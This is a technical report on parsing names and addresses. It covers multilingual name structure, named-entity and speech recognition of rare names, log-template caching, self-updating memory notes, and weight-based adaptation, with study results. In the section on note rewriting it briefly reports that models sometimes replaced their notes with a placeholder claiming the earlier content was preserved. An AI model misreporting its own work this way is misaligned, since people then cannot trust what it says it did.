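| María José Carreño Quiñones | First: María; middle: José Carreño; last: Quiñones | Given name María José; surnames Carreño (father's) and Quiñones (mother's) |
| 小林康宏 | First: 小林康宏; last: empty | Family name 小林 (Kobayashi); given name 康宏 (Yasuhiro) |

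The Icelandic record looks right, but Guðmundsdóttir isn't a family name. Björk's father is Guðmundur Gunnarsson, so software that groups relatives by last name would put the two in different families. The Spanish record cuts a given name in half, and letters based on it would address her as Señora Quiñones instead of Señora Carreño. The Japanese name has no spaces to split at. If the customer typed it in Latin letters as Kobayashi Yasuhiro, the program would split it but swap the family and given names.

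Many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a given name. According to the W3C, when a form requires a family name, they type something like "." or "Mr." to get past it.

Even a sophisticated program can't always split a full name correctly. The Unicode Consortium, which publishes a standard for displaying personal names, lists four possible readings of "Mary Beth Estrella". Beth could be a middle name, the second half of the given name, the first half of a surname, or the first of two surnames. The standard therefore doesn't cover parsing and relies on software to supply names already divided into parts.

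*A Pattern-Based Approach to Name and Address Parsing with Active Learning* (Mohammed, Syed and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that replaces each word with a code, such as G for a common given name, J for a suffix like "Junior" and W for an unknown word. An expert decides once what each pattern of codes means. For example, "Junior Doe" becomes JW, and the expert can specify that Junior is the given name in that pattern. But Björk Guðmundsdóttir and Kobayashi Yasuhiro both become WW if the parser's word list contains no part of either name. No single rule for WW can be right for both, because the given name comes first in one and second in the other.

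### A record that keeps the original name

A safer design stores the name exactly as the customer typed it and treats the parts as guesses. GEDCOM X, a format for family-history records, keeps the full text beside a list of labeled parts and can record the language. HL7's *Example StructureDefinition/HumanName (XML)* defines a similar record for health data, where the full text can accompany the parts or replace them. It has only one family-name field, so the surnames Carreño and Quiñones would have to share it. The Unicode format has a separate field for a second surname.

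The company could combine these ideas in a record like this:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 小林康宏 | Typed by the customer |
| Language | Japanese | Inferred from the delivery country |
| Part 1 | 小林, family name | Inferred from a list of surnames |
| Part 2 | 康宏, given name | Inferred from what remains |
| Pronunciation | Empty | Customer can add it |
| Form of address | Empty | Customer can add it |

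The list of parts can hold two surnames, a patronymic or a single given name. A program can later correct an inferred part, but it should never overwrite the full name. If the shipping label shows the full name, an error in splitting the name into parts can't affect the delivery.

The system needs the customer's help with the last two fields because it often can't work them out from the name alone. The surname 東海林 can be read as Tōkairin or Shōji, and several other surnames are also pronounced Shōji, so a program can't reliably convert the Latin spelling back to kanji. Knowing someone's family name also isn't enough to know how to address them. The Vietnamese politician Nguyễn Tấn Dũng has the family name Nguyễn, but is formally addressed as Mr. Dũng.

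### Recognizing a name from its context

Customers also write names in free text, as in "Leave the parcel with Kobayashi next door." Named-entity recognition finds each name in a text and labels it as a person, place, organization or something else. *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* (2006) describes an early approach that looked for capital letters, known parts of names and nearby words such as "President". The first of these clues is missing in Japanese, which has no capital letters.

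A language model can use the whole sentence to work out what kind of name an unfamiliar one is. After "leave the parcel with", almost any name will be a person's or a business's. But the model has also learned how different kinds of names tend to be spelled, and the spelling can outweigh the context.

Pham and colleagues measured this with more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir (Albania) and Versache (Versace). They put each name into five short texts that would make sense whether the name belonged to a person or a thing. The table shows the percentage of names that each system recognized as a person's. Flair is an older program built specifically to find names.

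| System | Popular US names | Names like places | Names like organizations | Names like minerals | All ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 98 | 65 | 58 | 86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6 | 98 | 46 | 61 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 87 | 59 | 12 | 72 |
| Flair | 96.5 | 93 | 83 | 41 | 83 |

Two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, recognized 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names, so much of this weakness may already be gone. Instructions that warned about unusual names and included one worked example also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 95%, although the example closely resembled the test.

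The test was deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure how often a model misses an ordinary unfamiliar name. Volunteers also struggled, recognizing 66% of a sample of names that models often got wrong, compared with 97% of common names.

*Padārtha* (2026), a test in classical Sanskrit, compares names that occur in its training data with names that don't. Every model found far more of the names that occur in the data. Gemini found 56% to 67% of the names absent from it, while models trained on the data depended more on memorized names. Gemini's own training data may include many of those absent names, so its score on names new to it could be lower.

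The trained models also had trouble when a familiar name had an unusual meaning. In the 1,227 cases where the correct label differed from the name's usual one, the models chose the usual label 27% to 33% of the time, at least as often as the correct one. If the company trained a system on its existing customers' names, it should therefore test the system on names left out of the training data, including some that can be both a person and a place.

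Coverage also varies by a name's origin. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) examined tools that guess a scientist's gender from their name. One tool classified about 90% of Western names but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean and Thai names. The study didn't test finding names in text, and many Chinese names in Latin letters don't indicate gender, but a system that depends on a list of known names could have similar gaps.

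### Copying the name exactly

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained for the task, with an older system on English news. Missed names made up 46% of the older system's errors and only 14% of Llama's, but Llama more often labeled text that the answer key didn't count as a name. Llama found the name in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", which the older system missed, and the researchers credit Llama's broad knowledge. Cuttitta played rugby for Italy, so Llama had probably seen his name before, and the example is weak evidence about new names.

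A model that finds a name still has to copy it token by token, and it could change the spelling. One sentence in the news data spells a soccer player's first name "Joceyln". A parser shouldn't decide for a customer to correct it to "Jocelyn". Llama copied reliably in this test, since none of its errors involved a name that was absent from the input. Copying is probably harder when the tokenizer splits a rare name into many pieces or raw bytes.

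The output format greatly affects how accurately models mark names. Zhan and colleagues trained eight models to mark names in several ways. When the models repeated the sentence with brackets around each name, their average F1 score on two general tests was 91.9. When they had to give the position of each name's first and last characters, it was 53.9, because language models are bad at counting characters.

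The company can also use the brackets to check the copying. A program removes them and compares the result with the customer's original message. If the two match exactly, the program takes the name from the original. Otherwise, it rejects the output and tries again.

### Giving a speech recognizer a list of names

Suppose the company also takes orders by phone. A speech recognizer has no written name to copy, so it must infer the spelling from the sound, and it often outputs a common word that sounds similar. Many systems therefore accept a list of expected names at run time, without retraining the model for each list.

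The simplest method adds a bonus to any candidate transcript that contains a listed name:

score(Y) = log P(Y | X) + λB(Y)

Here X is the recording, Y is a candidate transcript, B(Y) is the number of listed names in it, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a customer in San Francisco says "I'm on Font", meaning Font Boulevard. The recognizer gives "I'm on Bont" a log-probability of −1.4 and the correct transcript −2.0. With Font on the list and λ = 1, the correct transcript's score rises to −1.0, so the recognizer chooses it.

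The bonus can also create errors. If another customer says "I'm on foot", the recognizer might give the correct transcript a score of −0.5 and "I'm on Font" a score of −1.3. The bonus raises the wrong transcript to −0.3, above the correct one, so the system records a street the customer didn't mention. Longer lists make this more likely. If each irrelevant name had a 0.1% chance of displacing what the customer said, independently of the others, a list of 250 would cause an error in about 22% of calls.

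Other methods train the recognizer to use a list. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) adds two such methods to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. In one, the model compares its current state with a vector for each listed name, selects the best match or a special "nothing relevant" option, and then uses attention to read the spelling of any name it selected. In the other, each listed name becomes an extra token that the model can write in one step, much like a hypertoken.

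Speech language models, which accept both audio and text, can receive the names or a description of the topic in the prompt. Huber and Waibel suggest that mentioning the Pacific Rim could help such a model choose "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest".

The table shows word error rates on rare words in English YouTube recordings. The list for each recording contained its rare words, plus up to 250 irrelevant ones.

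| System | No list | Relevant words only | 100 irrelevant words added | 250 irrelevant words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, attention over the list | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, listed words as tokens | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR, words in prompt | 56.8% | 24.5% | 41.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, words in prompt | 51.6% | 5.1% | 20.9% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR, words in prompt | 60.2% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 27.9% |

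Prompting works very well with a short list but gets worse quickly as the list grows. The speech language models also did better when the relevant word came early in the prompt. On audiobook recordings, however, Qwen3-Omni was the most accurate system even with 250 irrelevant words.

A list that lacks the right word can cause more errors than no list. On recordings of company earnings calls, Whisper's error rate on rare words was 18.7% without a list. A list of 250 irrelevant words raised it to 22.0% with the attention method and 29.0% with the token method. Most of the token method's extra errors were false insertions, in which the model wrote a listed word that nobody had said.

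The irrelevant words were chosen at random. A real list of Tokyo districts would contain many similar-sounding names, so it would probably cause more confusion than a random list of the same length.

Shortening the list before transcription recovers much of the lost accuracy. Huber and Waibel had Qwen3-Omni check whether each listed word was in the recording, then gave the speech models only the words that passed. With 250 irrelevant words in the original list, this lowered the error rate on the YouTube recordings from 27.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3-Omni and from 48.3% to 25.7% for Qwen3-ASR, but every word needed a separate check. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a retrieval model to pick a few likely names from a large vocabulary. The address company could ask for the postal code first and load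 only the place names in that area.

Even a short list of names given to the recognizer doesn't specify how a customer will pronounce them. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) reports that errors persist on names with unusual spellings or pronunciations, and proposes adding common words to the prompt as pronunciation hints.

### Street names spoken by different people

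*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, February 2026) tested 15 speech recognition models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on San Francisco street names. The researchers recorded 78 people in the United States saying "I'm on" followed by each of 29 boulevard names, 2,262 recordings in all. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong, even though the researchers accepted misspellings that sounded right, such as "Servantes" for Cervantes.

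Overall word error rates can hide this problem. Whisper's large version had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong. The metric counts every word equally, so correctly transcribing easy words like "I'm" and "on" lowers the error rate even when the street name the driver needs is wrong.

Accuracy averaged 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people whose primary languages didn't include English. The second group had only ten people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared with all four companies' models. A second set of recordings covered 360 street names in 12 cities, spoken by 97 people, none of whom had English as their only primary language. Whisper models averaged about 24% accuracy on these recordings.

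Zhou and colleagues also tested whether missing context alone explained the errors. Telling the models to expect an address made almost no difference. Putting all 29 street names in the prompt raised average accuracy to only 76%, so the models often got the name wrong even when the prompt included it.

To estimate the practical harm, the researchers searched Google Maps for a small Whisper model's transcripts. The resulting locations were off by an average of 1.26 miles for speakers whose only primary language was English, and 2.4 miles for speakers without English as a primary language. The researchers estimate that this would add about 5 and 10 minutes to a taxi ride, respectively. These averages exclude the 9% of recordings for which Google Maps found no location.

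They also estimate that such errors could cost San Francisco's taxi passengers about 43,000 hours a year. They multiplied 2,000 phone bookings a day by 261 weekdays and 5 minutes. The calculation doesn't include an error rate, so the estimate is too high if the 5 minutes applies only to bookings with a wrong street name.

### What the 60% improvement measures

The researchers then fine-tuned the small Whisper model on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings. They first tried cloning the voices of people with foreign accents, but the cloned voices spoke English with an American or British accent. So they had the program speak a sentence in another language that included a street name, such as "Estoy en Washington", and extracted the audio of the name. Repeating this in 16 languages produced a wide range of pronunciations.

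Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning increased the share of street names a model transcribed correctly by nearly 60% in relative terms for people whose primary language isn't English. If the original model got 40% right, a 60% relative gain would bring it to 64%, which is an increase of 24 percentage points and a 40% reduction in errors.

The paper is inconsistent about this figure. Its introduction describes it as an improvement relative to the original error rate. The detailed results support the accuracy interpretation, but they give the 60% gain for people with both English and another primary language. For people without English as a primary language, accuracy more than doubled, a relative gain of 116%.

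The synthetic recordings behind these gains included the street names used in the test, so only the voices were new to the model. When the researchers trained the model only on other street names, accuracy rose from just over 40% to 46%. The largest improvements were for people with the worst initial results, although some of that pattern could be chance, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test.

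The method therefore suits a known list of names better than names nobody anticipated. A city can download all its street names and generate recordings of them, and the address company could do the same for Tokyo's districts. The company would have to repeat the process as new names appeared, or supply those names at run time.

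## Templates, glossaries and weights updated during use

When a customer corrects a badly parsed Tokyo address, the system can store the correction as a template to match against later addresses, as a note added to later prompts, or as a change to the model's weights.

### Grouping log lines with Drain

Most research on templates concerns software logs, the lines of text that programs write to record what they are doing. A log parser splits each line into a template (the wording a programmer wrote) and parameters (the values the program filled in). He, Zhu and colleagues (2017) note in *Drain* that developers can add hundreds of new logging statements a month, so new formats keep appearing.

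Drain builds its templates one line at a time, without any training data. Suppose the address company's delivery software writes these lines:

1. `Sent order 4821 to Berlin depot`
2. `Sent order 4822 to Paris depot`
3. `Sent order 4823 to Tokyo depot`

Drain sends each line down a tree with a fixed number of levels. The first level sorts lines by their number of words, and the next sorts them by their first word. Words that contain digits share one branch, so the tree doesn't grow a new branch for every number. All three lines have six words and begin with "Sent", so they reach the same short list of templates. Drain then compares the line with each template on the list:

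similarity = positions with the same word / number of words

The first line finds an empty list and becomes a template itself. The second matches it in four of six positions, a similarity of 0.67. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, Drain puts the two lines in one group and replaces the words that differ with wildcards:

`Sent order * to * depot`

A wildcard doesn't count as a match, so the third line also matches in four positions. It joins the group without changing the template.

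The line `Sent order 4824 to New York depot` has seven words, so Drain wrongly starts a new template for it. Drain can also merge lines that it should keep apart. *Small Is Beautiful* (Wang and Huo, 2026) gives the example of two database errors, `connection failed - Host: db-primary` and `connection refused - Host: db-cache`. These fragments match in three of five positions, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. A merge would correctly replace the host names with a wildcard, but it would also replace "failed" and "refused", so an engineer counting errors by template would see one problem instead of two.

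### Calling a language model once per format

A language model can often identify Berlin as a parameter from a single line, but calling the model for millions of lines would be slow and expensive. *LILAC* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore caches the model's templates and calls the model only when a line matches none of them. It then adds three similar examples to the prompt, chosen from 32 lines with known templates.

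Suppose the model reads the Berlin line and mistakes the city for part of the template, so the cache now contains `Sent order * to Berlin depot`. The Paris line doesn't match. The program calls the model again, and this time gets `Sent order * to * depot`. Before storing the new template, it looks for cached ones with the same opening words and compares them:

similarity = 2 × LCS / (n₁ + n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two templates, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. The result is 2 × 5 / 12 = 0.83. LILAC's threshold is 0.8, so the program merges the templates and Berlin becomes a wildcard. The merge would have fixed the error even if the model had made the same mistake with Paris, because the two city names would still have differed. The Tokyo line then needs no model call, and neither does the New York line, because a wildcard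 in LILAC can cover several words.

Jiang and colleagues tested LILAC on logs from 14 systems, with an average of 3.6 million lines each. It called the model about 280 times per system, or once every 13,000 lines. The logs had an average of 249 true templates per system, so few of the calls were unnecessary. LILAC took 570 seconds per system, compared with 425 for Drain.

Wang and Huo later ran several parsers on the same logs with a much smaller language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. LUNAR is an earlier parser that needs no labeled examples, and EFParser is Wang and Huo's own. The template score in the last column is an F1 score that counts every template equally, regardless of how many log lines it covers.

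| Parser | Language model | Lines in the right group | Lines parsed exactly | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | None | 84.3% | 46.8% | 28.2 |
| LILAC, examples chosen for each line | GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 84.2% | 81.0 |
| LILAC, four fixed examples | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 82.8% | 61.3% | 51.8 |
| LUNAR | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 88.6% | 75.9% | 72.4 |
| EFParser | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 92.2% | 88.9% | about 78 |

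In the logs of a health app, the parser Drain put 86% of lines in the right group, but its template score was 0.4 out of 100. A few templates produce most of the lines, so a parser can score well on lines while getting nearly every rare format wrong.

The cache also makes a parser more accurate, because language models sometimes parse two similar lines differently and a cache gives both the same template. When Jiang and colleagues added their cache to LogPPT, an older parser built on a small language model, the share of lines in the right group rose from 61% to 91%. *VarParser* (2026) addresses the same inconsistency by masking numbers, file paths and network addresses before it checks the cache.

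These logs are public, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may have been trained on them. Accuracy on a company's private formats could be lower.

### How a cached mistake spreads

A wrong template affects every later line that matches it, and some wrong templates are hard to find again. LILAC searches for similar templates from the first word onward. If the model mistakes a changing first word, or parameter, for a fixed one, LILAC won't find that template when it searches with a line that starts differently. Wang and Huo report that about 10% of the templates in one set of Linux logs begin with a parameter.

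EFParser keeps a second index of templates, sorted by length, so it can find similar ones even when their first words differ. It merges differing words only if they contain the same kinds of characters, at least one is a likely parameter, such as a name or number, and none is a verb. These rules let it merge the two host names while keeping "failed" and "refused" separate. Before storing a template, EFParser checks that the template fits the original line and corrects common errors, such as a wildcard in place of an ordinary word.

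The address company could cache address formats in a similar way. A language model would parse the first Tokyo address and store its pattern of prefecture, ward, town area, chōme, block and building. Later addresses with that pattern would need no model call.

Bad merges are a risk here too. Some Japanese districts have no chōme, so their addresses have only two numbers where 2-21-1 Shibuya has three. If the program merged both patterns into one with a wildcard for all the numbers, it could no longer tell whether the first number was a chōme or a block. The company should store each original address with the template that parsed it, so that when someone corrects a template, a program can find and re-parse every affected address.

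### Notes that a model writes for itself

A template can't explain that "-ku" marks a ward, or when a number is a chōme. A model can write such rules down in a glossary and read them before later tasks. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a system that does this in two steps:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)
Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The model first answers a question with the current notes in its prompt. Then a model, usually the same one, reads the question, the answer and the old notes, and writes a new version of the notes. It selects which lessons to keep without seeing the correct answer. Another version of the system retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and updates the notes before answering.

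The largest gain was on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles on its own, 19% with better instructions but no notes, and 99% with notes. Early on, it wrote a short program that tried every combination and saved it for later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

Notes help most when one lesson applies to many later tasks. For example, a rule about the order of Japanese addresses would help with most addresses in Japan, far more than a note about one obscure village would.

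Some of the reported gains came from better instructions. Claude's score on a 2024 math contest rose from 23% to 50%, but the same instructions without notes raised it only to 37%. The contest had only 30 questions, so the notes added four correct answers. Notes can also lower scores, as when GPT-4o fell from 53% to 44% on an engineering test with one version of the system. Smaller models gained less overall, partly because they produced fewer correct solutions to save.

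### When rewriting destroys the notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet replaces all its notes at every update, so any note the model doesn't copy into the new version is lost. Suzgun and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a placeholder stating that the earlier content was preserved, instead of copying it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

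Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the entry helped or misled the model. After a task, one model call extracts lessons and another proposes new entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries and removes near-duplicates. In the address company's glossary, an entry might look like this:

`[jp-014] In Tokyo addresses, the part ending in 区 or -ku is usually a ward. Helpful: 41. Harmful: 1.`

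*AgentStream* (2026), a test of agents that learn from a stream of tasks, instructs the model to prefer ACE entries with good records and to name the entries that influence its decisions. An engineer can then look for entries that keep appearing alongside wrong answers, although a model's account of what influenced it isn't always accurate.

The table compares the two systems when they update their notes after each task.

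| Test | No notes | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no answer key | ACE, no answer key | ACE, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 42.4 | 51.9 | 56.1 | not reported |
| FiNER (labeling financial terms) | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 76.7 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 76.5 |

The AppWorld figures average four scores, some of them on harder tasks, so they are lower than those in the collapse example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues highlight a score of 59.5 for ACE on AppWorld, but that version already had notes from separate training tasks. The 56.1 in the table is a fairer comparison.

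FiNER is the closest of the three tests to address parsing, because the model assigns each term one of 139 labels. On this test, notes made both systems worse when the systems had no answer key, and ACE improved only when it had one. An agent on AppWorld, by contrast, can see whether its code runs. The address company would have customer corrections and failed deliveries, but it would get no warning of a wrong parse if the parcel still arrived.

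ACE is also cheaper than full rewriting. On FiNER, it cost $2.90, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. It can still be expensive, though. *Harness as a Language* (2026) found that ACE's note-writing calls cost ten times as much per task as the paper's own method. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent improves both the notes and the procedure for writing them. This method needed about a fifth as many practice attempts as ACE.

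### Newer models still damage their notes

Better models can still lose accuracy when they repeatedly update their own notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without notes, and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After repeated updates, its accuracy on those puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote notes on all the puzzles in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 100%, so the information itself didn't cause the drop.

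Some decline in accuracy is likely by chance when the puzzles are chosen because a model has just solved them. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the decline in a larger experiment, where average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

The researchers also let four newer models inspect, edit and delete their own notes while they worked through 400 steps.

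| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

A model's best score is partly luck, so some drop afterward is normal. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended ten points below the scores they got without notes. Claude ended eight points above its original level, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues write that every model fell to its original level or lower.

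Models can introduce errors into their stored lessons by combining lessons from tasks that only look similar, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applies, or drawing overly specific lessons from repetitive examples. Dropped conditions could easily affect an address glossary. A model might first write "in Shibuya 2-chōme, the first of three numbers is the chōme" and later shorten this to "in Japan, the first number is the chōme". The shorter rule fails wherever an address has no chōme.

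The simplest remedy is to keep the original examples. Agents that could keep, delete or summarize raw examples mostly kept them and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize. However, raw examples take up more and more space, so a large system would eventually need to retrieve a few at a time or summarize some.

Other researchers limit how far a bad note can spread. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate notes for different kinds of tasks and makes a rule general only when evidence from several kinds supports it. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) uses randomized experiments on practice tasks to decide which notes to keep. The address company could run a similar experiment by including a note in the prompt for a random half of its test addresses and comparing the error rates.

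### Training on the model's own confidence

Changing a model's weights normally requires correct answers to train on, and a deployed system rarely has them. Entropy minimization avoids this by training the model to be more confident. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A 70–30 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.61, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has 0. After each batch of inputs, the program adjusts some of the weights θ to reduce the entropy, where η sets the size of the step:

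θ_new = θ − η ∇H

This can help when the model's first guesses are mostly right, because it strengthens them. But the formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to every input with complete certainty gets a perfect score.

A small example shows how a model can collapse in this way. Suppose one part of the parser chooses between a Western and a Japanese layout for addresses in Latin letters. Let z be the Western score minus the Japanese score, so the probability of the Western layout is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Reducing the entropy pushes z in this direction:

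−dH/dz = p(1 − p)z

The push has the same sign as z, so it strengthens whichever answer the model already rates as more likely. Suppose a batch contains three Western addresses, each with a 70% probability of the Western layout, and one Tokyo address with a 30% probability. Then z is 0.85 for each Western address and −0.85 for the Tokyo address. If the program can adjust only a single number that it adds to every z, each Western address pushes that number up by 0.18 and the Tokyo address pushes it down by 0.18, so the number rises. Once it has risen by 0.85, the Tokyo address reaches 50%, and any further rise makes the Tokyo address push the number up too. The parser ends up labeling every address Western with near certainty.

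A real model has many weights that respond differently to different inputs, so it won't necessarily collapse. The risk is greatest when one kind of input dominates, as Western addresses do here. Engineers can add a term to the loss that rewards varied predictions across a batch, but this term would push the model toward wrong answers when every address really is Japanese.

Models that write text have a similar weakness, because a stock sentence can have very low entropy. One summarization model produced such a sentence, a copyright notice, for unfamiliar news articles. Training that model to be more confident could make it write the notice more often.

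Periodic resets limit the damage by restoring a saved copy of the weights after a fixed number of inputs, but they also erase any useful adaptation. If the parser needs 200 addresses to adapt to a new format, a reset every 1,000 addresses leaves it partly adapted for 20% of them, and a reset every 250 leaves it partly adapted for 80%. A company could instead keep a small set of addresses with known answers and reset the weights only when accuracy on that set falls.

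### Training on the current input

Test-time training creates practice questions with known answers from the material at hand. Suppose the prompt contains three correctly parsed Tokyo addresses. The program hides one answer, trains the model to produce it from the other two examples, and repeats this for each address. The loss is:

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, the other examples)

Here xⱼ is an address and yⱼ is its correct parse. The model then parses the customer's address, and the program can restore the original weights. A confident wrong answer raises this loss, so the model can't do well just by becoming more certain. It can still memorize an answer, though. If all three examples are in Shibuya, a model that always writes 渋谷区 as the ward gets the ward right in all of them but fails on an address from Shinjuku.

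Some newer model designs build in a similar process, using updates like those in training to change a small internal memory as they read. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues point out in *Cartridges* (2025) that these designs require training a new model from scratch and are worse than ordinary attention at recalling details.

Updating the weights may be only modestly better than using the prompt. In the agent tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates added about two percentage points to the result from replaying past attempts in the prompt.

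### Turning a long text into trained numbers

A company with a good reference text, such as a long guide to Japanese addresses, can train on it once instead of putting it in every prompt. When a model reads a prompt, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. For a 128,000-token prompt, these vectors take up 84 gigabytes in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

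Eyuboglu and colleagues replace them with a much smaller set of trained vectors, which they call a Cartridge. The model's weights stay fixed. Training a Cartridge to predict the text word for word made it memorize the text almost perfectly, but the model then answered other kinds of questions poorly. Their method therefore has the model write questions and answers about short passages of the text. It then trains the Cartridge to minimize the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities:

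D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i when the model has the passage in its prompt, and qᵢ is the probability when it has only the Cartridge. Copying all the probabilities gives the Cartridge more information than copying only the token the model chose.

They tested this by translating Kalamang into English with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The full grammar book is 484,000 tokens long, far more than the model can read at once. A Cartridge trained on all of it scored 11.0 chrF points higher than a prompt with the first 130,000 tokens. The prompt left out most of the book, so this comparison favors the Cartridge. In a fairer test, the Cartridge matched a prompt containing a 60,000-token version of the book that people had edited down to the material useful for translation.

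Across the main tests, Cartridges matched the quality of a full prompt while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Training one took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics cards, equivalent to four hours on a single card. Spread over 10,000 requests, that is about 1.4 seconds of single-card time per request, but the training would be a waste for a guide that the company used only a few times.

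Keeping the weights fixed also protected the model's other abilities. When the researchers stored the book in LoRA weights instead, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they increased storage. With Cartridges, it fell only to 54.3%.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) puts the text into the model's ordinary weights. It first splits the text into separate rules and facts. A model selects a few that belong together and writes a question that requires them, guided by three real questions. It then answers the question with only the relevant rules in its prompt, and training teaches the model to give the same answer without them.

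In a test with 30 discount rules for a store, SIEVE calculated 36% of prices correctly when it answered its practice questions with only the relevant rules in the prompt, and 30% when it used all 30. The method also requires a model that can already use the rules. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

Asawa and colleagues tested a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on Kalamang, using a 50,000-token selection of grammar and vocabulary. The chrF scores were 15.9 with no material, 19.1 with a Cartridge and 24.5 with SIEVE. They write in one passage that SIEVE can match a prompt containing the material, but in another that both methods fall short of it. Training the Cartridge changed far fewer parameters than SIEVE did, so the gap between their scores isn't due only to SIEVE's better practice questions.

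The main comparisons for both methods leave out retrieval. In tests by Aycock and colleagues, retrieved sentence pairs worked almost as well as the whole Kalamang book, so the address company should try retrieving the relevant part of its guide before it trains anything.

### Choosing where to store a correction

The best place to store a correction depends partly on how likely it is to change. A ward's name can go in a template or a note, where an employee can edit it in seconds. Training makes more sense for a large, stable body of rules that the system needs all the time. If the company keeps the original addresses and corrections, it can rebuild the templates, notes or weights after an error.

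| | Templates | Glossary notes | Trained weights or Cartridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A new template works on the next matching input | A new note works in the next prompt that includes it | A change works after training, which takes about 30 minutes for a Cartridge |
| Cost | One model call per new format, then almost nothing | Model calls to write notes, plus extra tokens in later prompts | High at first, then little or nothing per request |
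| Ease of inspection | High: people can read the template and the inputs it matched | Fairly high: people can read each note, but its effect on an answer is less clear | Low: people have to infer what the model learned from its behavior |
| Ease of reversal | High: delete the template and re-parse the inputs it affected | High if the system keeps old versions, low if it overwrites them | Easy to undo entirely by restoring the old weights or removing the Cartridge, but hard to remove a single fact |

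## Measuring performance under distribution shift

Whether the company stores its corrections as templates, notes or weights, it needs to know if they help with kinds of addresses the system hasn't seen. In the usual test, like the one behind libpostal's 99.45% accuracy figure, developers set aside a random sample of the data and train the system on the rest, so the test measures accuracy only on familiar kinds of addresses.

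### Building an unfamiliar test

One remedy is to hold out whole groups, as Yassine and colleagues did when they tested their parsers on 41 countries absent from training. This can lower scores a lot. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes, small models that read a language model's internal vectors, to rate language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings, the probes averaged 0.587 on familiar collections of texts and 0.379 on collections held out of training. The probes had apparently relied on clues such as a text's language and topic.

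Holding out a group for testing works only if none of its examples appear in the training data. A random split could put 2-21-1 Shibuya in the training set and 2-21-2 Shibuya in the test set, and a parser could then get the second address right by copying the first.

The company can also train on addresses it received before a certain date and test on later ones. This gives a realistic estimate of next year's accuracy, including on new streets and renamed towns. It tests unfamiliar formats less well, because most of next year's addresses will look like this year's.

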